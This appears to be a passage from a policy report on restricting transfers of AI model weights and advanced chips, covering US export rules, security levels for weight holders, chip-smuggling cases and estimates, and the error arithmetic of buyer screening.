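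A year after BIS abandoned the rule, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). It also found that the decision not to enforce the rule counted as a new rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. BIS removed the control on weights in November 2026, as Holland & Knight confirm.

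The government can still intervene in particular cases, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. But officials can only stop a transfer they know about, and the 2025 control no longer requires developers to apply for a licence. This could matter most in a bankruptcy, because a foreign company that bought only the weights might not be buying an American business, and the committee that reviews foreign takeovers might then have no authority over the sale. A narrower licence requirement, limited to private transfers of the few most capable models, would close that gap without treating recipients such as a Polish hospital as likely threats.

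### Security conditions for a recipient

RAND interviewed 32 experts and described five levels of security, each designed to stop more capable attackers than the one before. It intended them as benchmarks for security teams, not as a complete standard. The measures for level 5 in this table come from a later draft standard.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
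| 1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Dedicated devices, several people to approve sensitive access, elite outside testers |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
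| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks, two people present near the equipment |

The leading developers are still well below the top of this scale. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) cites a December 2026 Financial Times report that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. This fits Anthropic's own security standard, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which covers criminals, employees and corporate spies, but covers state hackers only if they use broad, untargeted methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, although a skilled thief might leave no sign.

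*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) began turning level 5 into detailed requirements. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would stay in an enclave inside a single building, and a physical limit on outgoing data would prevent theft even if every other defence failed. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips, so that developers could reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

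A small company would struggle to meet the requirements well below level 5. Level 2 already requires qualified security staff to be available at all times. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 40 hours each, which would leave a six-person start-up with at most one employee to use the model. Level 3 also requires staff with experience of state-backed hackers and a programme to watch for disloyal employees, which is hard to run independently when everyone works in the same room.

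A new company also has no track record to show that its security works. It can hire outside testers and show the developer their report, but the report covers only the company's security at the time of the test.

The abandoned US rule contained a condition that would be useful in a private contract. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the holder had to restrict that connection to a narrow interface, such as one for sending requests to the model. Extracting a two-terabyte file in six months takes about 127 kilobytes a second, or roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second. A small research team reading a model's answers needs far less than that, so it could accept a lower limit with little disruption. The rule also required the weights to be on devices that no other organisation used, and an accredited outside firm to certify the site's security each year.

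A developer at security level 3 gains little by demanding level 5 from a recipient, since a thief would attack the developer instead. A reasonable minimum is for the recipient to be as secure as the developer. Small recipients that cannot meet this standard could study or retrain the model at a secure site run by someone else, without taking the weights away.

Special hardware may eventually offer another solution. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes devices that would protect weights even in highly sensitive national-security settings. Today's commercial chips are not enough because, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, their makers do not design the protections to withstand physical attacks, and a dishonest recipient would have physical access to the machine.

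### When open models are nearly as good

Vetting the recipients of a closed model achieves little if anyone can download an open one of similar ability. Refused applicants can switch to the open model within minutes, and the vetting may still require weeks of paperwork from honest applicants. In 2026 the difference between the best closed and open models was fairly small. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that US government testers put the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May. In July they judged another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier.

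But six months can be valuable, for instance to defenders repairing software before attackers get an open model with the same skill. A leak of the weights would end this head start immediately. The average gap may also understate the gap in a particular dangerous skill, especially if developers of open models leave the relevant data out of training, as Evo 2's did.

The security conditions should last only as long as the closed model has a dangerous ability that open models lack. A developer could write this into the licence by naming the abilities that justify the restrictions and having an independent laboratory compare the model with the best open ones every three months. Once an open model matched the closed one on all the named abilities, the recipient could stop paying for the extra security. The developer might still want to keep the weights secret for commercial reasons, but it would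 then have to justify the cost to its customer on those grounds.

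## Checking buyers after the sale and counting errors

A developer that reviews a licence every three months can also check whether the holder has changed since it was approved. Founders sell their shares, new tenants replace old ones, a lender may take over the chips after a default, and falling rents can tempt an honest owner to sell the chips to a smuggler.

If 2% of approved buyers become unsuitable each year and nobody checks them again, almost 10% are unsuitable after five years. A yearly review that finds nine in ten unsuitable buyers would keep the share between about 0.2% just after each review and 2.2% just before the next.

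### What each check can detect

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Missing, unpowered or boxed chips | Chips that leave after the visit |
| Comparison of imports with installed chips | A shortfall across all of a buyer's sites | Purchases through companies that nobody counted |
| Location check | A chip that has moved or stopped responding | Who is using a chip that stays put |
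| Usage records | New tenants, or a tenant whose work has changed | A tenant's hidden principal |
| Renewal of approval | New owners, lenders, managers and customers | Changes that the buyer conceals |

Inspectors learn more when they choose which servers to see. Suppose a buyer has diverted 10% of its servers. If an inspector picks 20 serial numbers at random from the seller's delivery records and asks to see those servers, there is an 88% chance that at least one is missing. If the buyer has diverted only 1%, the chance falls to 18%. The inspector should read each serial number from a running server, since the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly set out dummy equipment.

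One visit is rarely enough to clear a buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that a broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, but it still lists the order's 2,400 chips among alleged diversions. Malaysia's trade ministry said that its visits to data centres used by Megaspeed's subsidiary did not mean it had cleared the company, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

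Comparing the number of chips a company imported with the number installed can expose a shortfall at sites no inspector has visited. At Megaspeed, Nvidia at first counted only about 86,000 of at least 136,000 imported chips. Governments can also compare two countries' trade records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling, but officials can use it to decide which shipments to examine.

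When customers use chips remotely, the chips never move, so usage records matter more than inspections. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, according to The Straits Times. A partner with 30% Chinese business when approved could exceed that limit by signing one large Chinese tenant, and Nvidia would learn of it only from later records. Malaysian rules do not require data centres to name their end users, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market.

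Buyers should have to renew their approval on a fixed date and whenever their owner, main funder or largest tenant changes. Small buyers with nothing new to report should be able to use a short form.

If a check raises a serious doubt, the seller can suspend the buyer. A chip maker can only withhold deliveries, parts and software, but others may be able to do more. After Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia had its investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host or serve them, The Straits Times reported. This can also cut off innocent tenants, so a seller that only suspects a problem should first stop new deliveries and give the buyer, say, ten working days to explain. If someone seems to be stealing weights or attacking a hospital, the developer should suspend access before asking for an explanation.

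### Chip location checks

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds must come from within 500 kilometres. With a server in Singapore, a chip in Johor can meet that limit, but one in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little, because busy networks also cause delays. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, so the seller should treat a long silence as a reason to visit.

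Congress is close to requiring something like this. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not require tracking technology or a remote off switch, and it let the Commerce Department accept companies' existing security practices. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that chip makers would have to report credible information about diversion.

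Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package, which Congress had yet to pass. The bill would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. A company might therefore comply by counting its stock, and much will depend on the regulations the department writes.

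Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits. That weakens the argument about feasibility. But a neocloud controls the machines the software runs on, so auditors will need to know how well the software resists tampering.

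### Who carries out the checks

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Export control officers at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of all the checks. If 25 officers shared that work, each did about 65 checks, or more than one a week. The checks covered every kind of good that BIS controls, so only part of the officers' time can have gone to AI chips.

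BIS has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, almost double its previous budget. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* says the money would pay for 290 new agents and raise the number of officers abroad from 25 to more than 65. At the same rate per officer, 65 officers could make about 4,200 checks a year. The agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026).

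Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but they are a poor measure of how well BIS prevents diversion. One case about chip-design software produced $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has told Congress that enforcement agents bring in three to ten times their cost in fines. An agency that judged itself by that ratio would pursue established companies first, because they can pay and front companies disappear.

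### How the Singapore fraud case came to light

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with lying to the suppliers of servers that might have contained Nvidia chips. The investigation followed an anonymous tip-off, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. Prosecutors later alleged that Alan Wei, then chief executive of the Aperia Group, and two colleagues had told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user. Another man, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out. The servers went to Malaysia, and The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* reports that officials did not know whether they stayed there. The Straits Times reported in July 2026 that Wei and the three Aperia companies were contesting all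 the charges.

Charges in November 2026 against a fifth person give a clearer idea of what a later check might have found. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* says that two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, for more than $100 million. If so, Aperia, the supposed end user, was passing on an average of about 22 servers at a time for nine months. A supplier that had asked to see a random sample of its servers running at Aperia's site would have had a good chance of noticing that some were gone.

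National statistics were only a vague sign of wrongdoing. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in one year, but only 1% of its chips went there. Many honest companies pay for equipment through a Singapore office and install it elsewhere, so no one could identify a dishonest company from the mismatch.

The main charges concern fraud against suppliers, so prosecutors do not have to show that anyone broke American export law or that a chip reached China. This is a good reason to ask every buyer for a statement naming the user, the address and the period of use. Inspectors can also check these details.

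American officials may soon get more tip-offs. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill, which then went to the House, would also require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. Employees of a front company often know things that a questionnaire wouldn't reveal, but a share of the fine is worth little to them if the company can't pay it.

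### How many chips are diverted?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two methods. For the first, Epoch AI collected court cases and news reports from 2024 and 2025, which alleged that about 282,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or left lawful supply chains. It reduced this number to allow for false reports and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to allow for undetected cases. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of all diversion, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The result depends heavily on this detection rate. If chips equal to 130,000 H100s from the known cases reached China, the total would be 1.3 million at a detection rate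 of 10%, but about 160,000 at 80%. This method gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

For the second method, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for chips that bypassed dealers. The median estimate was about 700,000.

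Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk used that work to reach a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI used it for its own dealer method. All three could therefore share the same mistakes, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total, and possibly none of Megaspeed's chips went to China. Epoch AI allows for this in its range.

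Researchers have found signs of diversion elsewhere but have no complete count. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that studies illicit networks, counted only chips explicitly mentioned in documents and trade data from a six-month period, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the total. Mint's *Nvidia processors power Chinese AI data centre projects worth $3 billion* reports that Reuters found Chinese projects that specify restricted chips, including one in Gansu province expected to hold about 3,072 Nvidia processors. The tender documents did not show whether the chips had been delivered.

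### How much computing power does China rent abroad?

Remote access was mostly lawful before the November rule, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimate. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access would supply about 24% of China's computing power by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of the data centres involved were in South-East Asia, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026).

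IFP added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* puts IFP's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them remote. Those rounded figures give a remote share of 22%, so the unrounded remote total was probably nearer 1.1 million. IFP warns that remote access is hard to measure because cloud companies rarely say who their customers are or how much each one uses. Its 2027 forecast predates the November rule and may be too high if BIS enforces that rule.

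ChinaTalk's estimate fell from more than a third in April to about a fifth in November. ChinaTalk built a new model between the two estimates, so the drop does not show that Chinese companies were renting less.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses public data, which can only narrow the answer to between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure starts from the roughly 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves 16 million, and removing capacity set aside for leading American developers leaves about 9 million. That is an upper limit on what China could be renting, and it is nearly twice IFP's estimate of China's total computing power.

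None of these estimates gives the share of buyers who are dishonest, which the designer of a test most needs to know. But the alleged cases suggest that a few large buyers account for most diverted chips. A programme should therefore count its errors by quantity of chips as well as by number of buyers, because a test could exclude nine in ten dishonest buyers and still admit the one who diverts the most chips.

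### The arithmetic of errors

Suppose 10,000 companies apply and 1% of them, or 100, are bad. A test catches 90% of the bad applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the good ones. It admits 10 bad applicants and refuses 495 good ones. Of the 585 applicants refused, only 90, or about 15%, are bad.

The share of refusals that are correct depends heavily on how common bad applicants are. If 10% were bad, the same test would refuse 900 bad companies and 450 good ones, so two-thirds of its refusals would be correct. If only 0.1% were bad, fewer than 2% of its refusals would be correct.

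A second test of equal accuracy can reduce either error, but it increases the other.

| Procedure | Bad buyers admitted | Good buyers refused | Share of refusals that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Retest everyone refused | 19 | 25 | 76% |
| Retest everyone admitted | 1 | 965 | 9% |
| Appeal used by half the good and all the bad | 19 | 260 | 24% |

Retesting the refused companies lets in 470 more good buyers and nine more bad ones. This is worthwhile if the harm from one bad buyer is less than about 52 times the benefit from one good buyer. If the harm is greater, the programme should instead retest the companies it admitted. A developer might reasonably retest refused companies for API access and admitted companies for model weights.

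Automatically reviewing every refusal works better than relying on appeals, because some honest applicants never appeal. A small firm may have no lawyer or may buy from someone else, while a determined smuggler will appeal every time.

The table assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same documents, a front company with good forgeries will pass both, and an honest start-up without audited accounts will fail both. The second test should use different evidence, such as a site visit or a call to the intended user.

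Checks after the sale can also flag more good buyers than bad ones. Suppose an annual inspection of the 9,415 companies that passed the single test detects half of the ten bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag five bad buyers and 94 good ones. Suspending all 99 would mostly punish honest companies, so the first response to a flag should normally be to ask the company about it.

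The people running a real programme don't know which buyers are bad, so they have to estimate their errors. They can measure wrongful refusals with fairly little work by investigating 100 randomly chosen refused applicants, about 85 of whom would be honest in the example. Wrongful admissions are too rare to measure this way. A random audit of 300 admitted buyers would probably find no bad ones, but the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 94 bad buyers. Auditors should therefore inspect all the largest buyers and check the rest at random.

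### What a programme should publish

Outsiders can judge a programme only if it publishes its results as well as its rules. Each year it should report:

- how many applications it received, by product, country and size of applicant
- how many it approved, refused, returned without a decision or left waiting, and how long decisions took
- the main reason for each refusal, in broad categories
- how many applicants appealed and how many succeeded
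- how many approvals it later suspended or revoked, and what prompted each case
- how many inspections it made and how many found a problem

BIS publishes part of this in its annual report to Congress. The report gives the number of end-use checks before and after shipment, and counts 455 warning letters, 705 detained shipments, 232 seizures and 29 orders denying export privileges. It also says that BIS granted only 16 new licences for companies on its blacklist in the last three quarters of 2025. To judge the quality of those decisions, a reader would also need to know how many companies applied and why the others failed.

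Applications returned without a decision, such as ByteDance's and Alibaba's for H200 chips, need their own category. Leaving them out of the refusal rate would make BIS look more generous than it was. Applicants also have fewer ways to find out what went wrong, since BIS reportedly told its licensing staff not to discuss cases informally. Published reasons would help them decide whether to reapply.

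Anthropic and OpenAI publish conditions for their trusted-access tiers, which help applicants decide whether to apply. But judging how well those conditions work requires figures on refusals, appeals and later revocations.

A programme can publish yearly totals without naming anyone or revealing how it detects fraud. If the programme is very small, though, readers might identify the single hospital or foreign company it refused. Such a programme could combine several years of results, or let an independent auditor examine the individual cases and publish the error rates.
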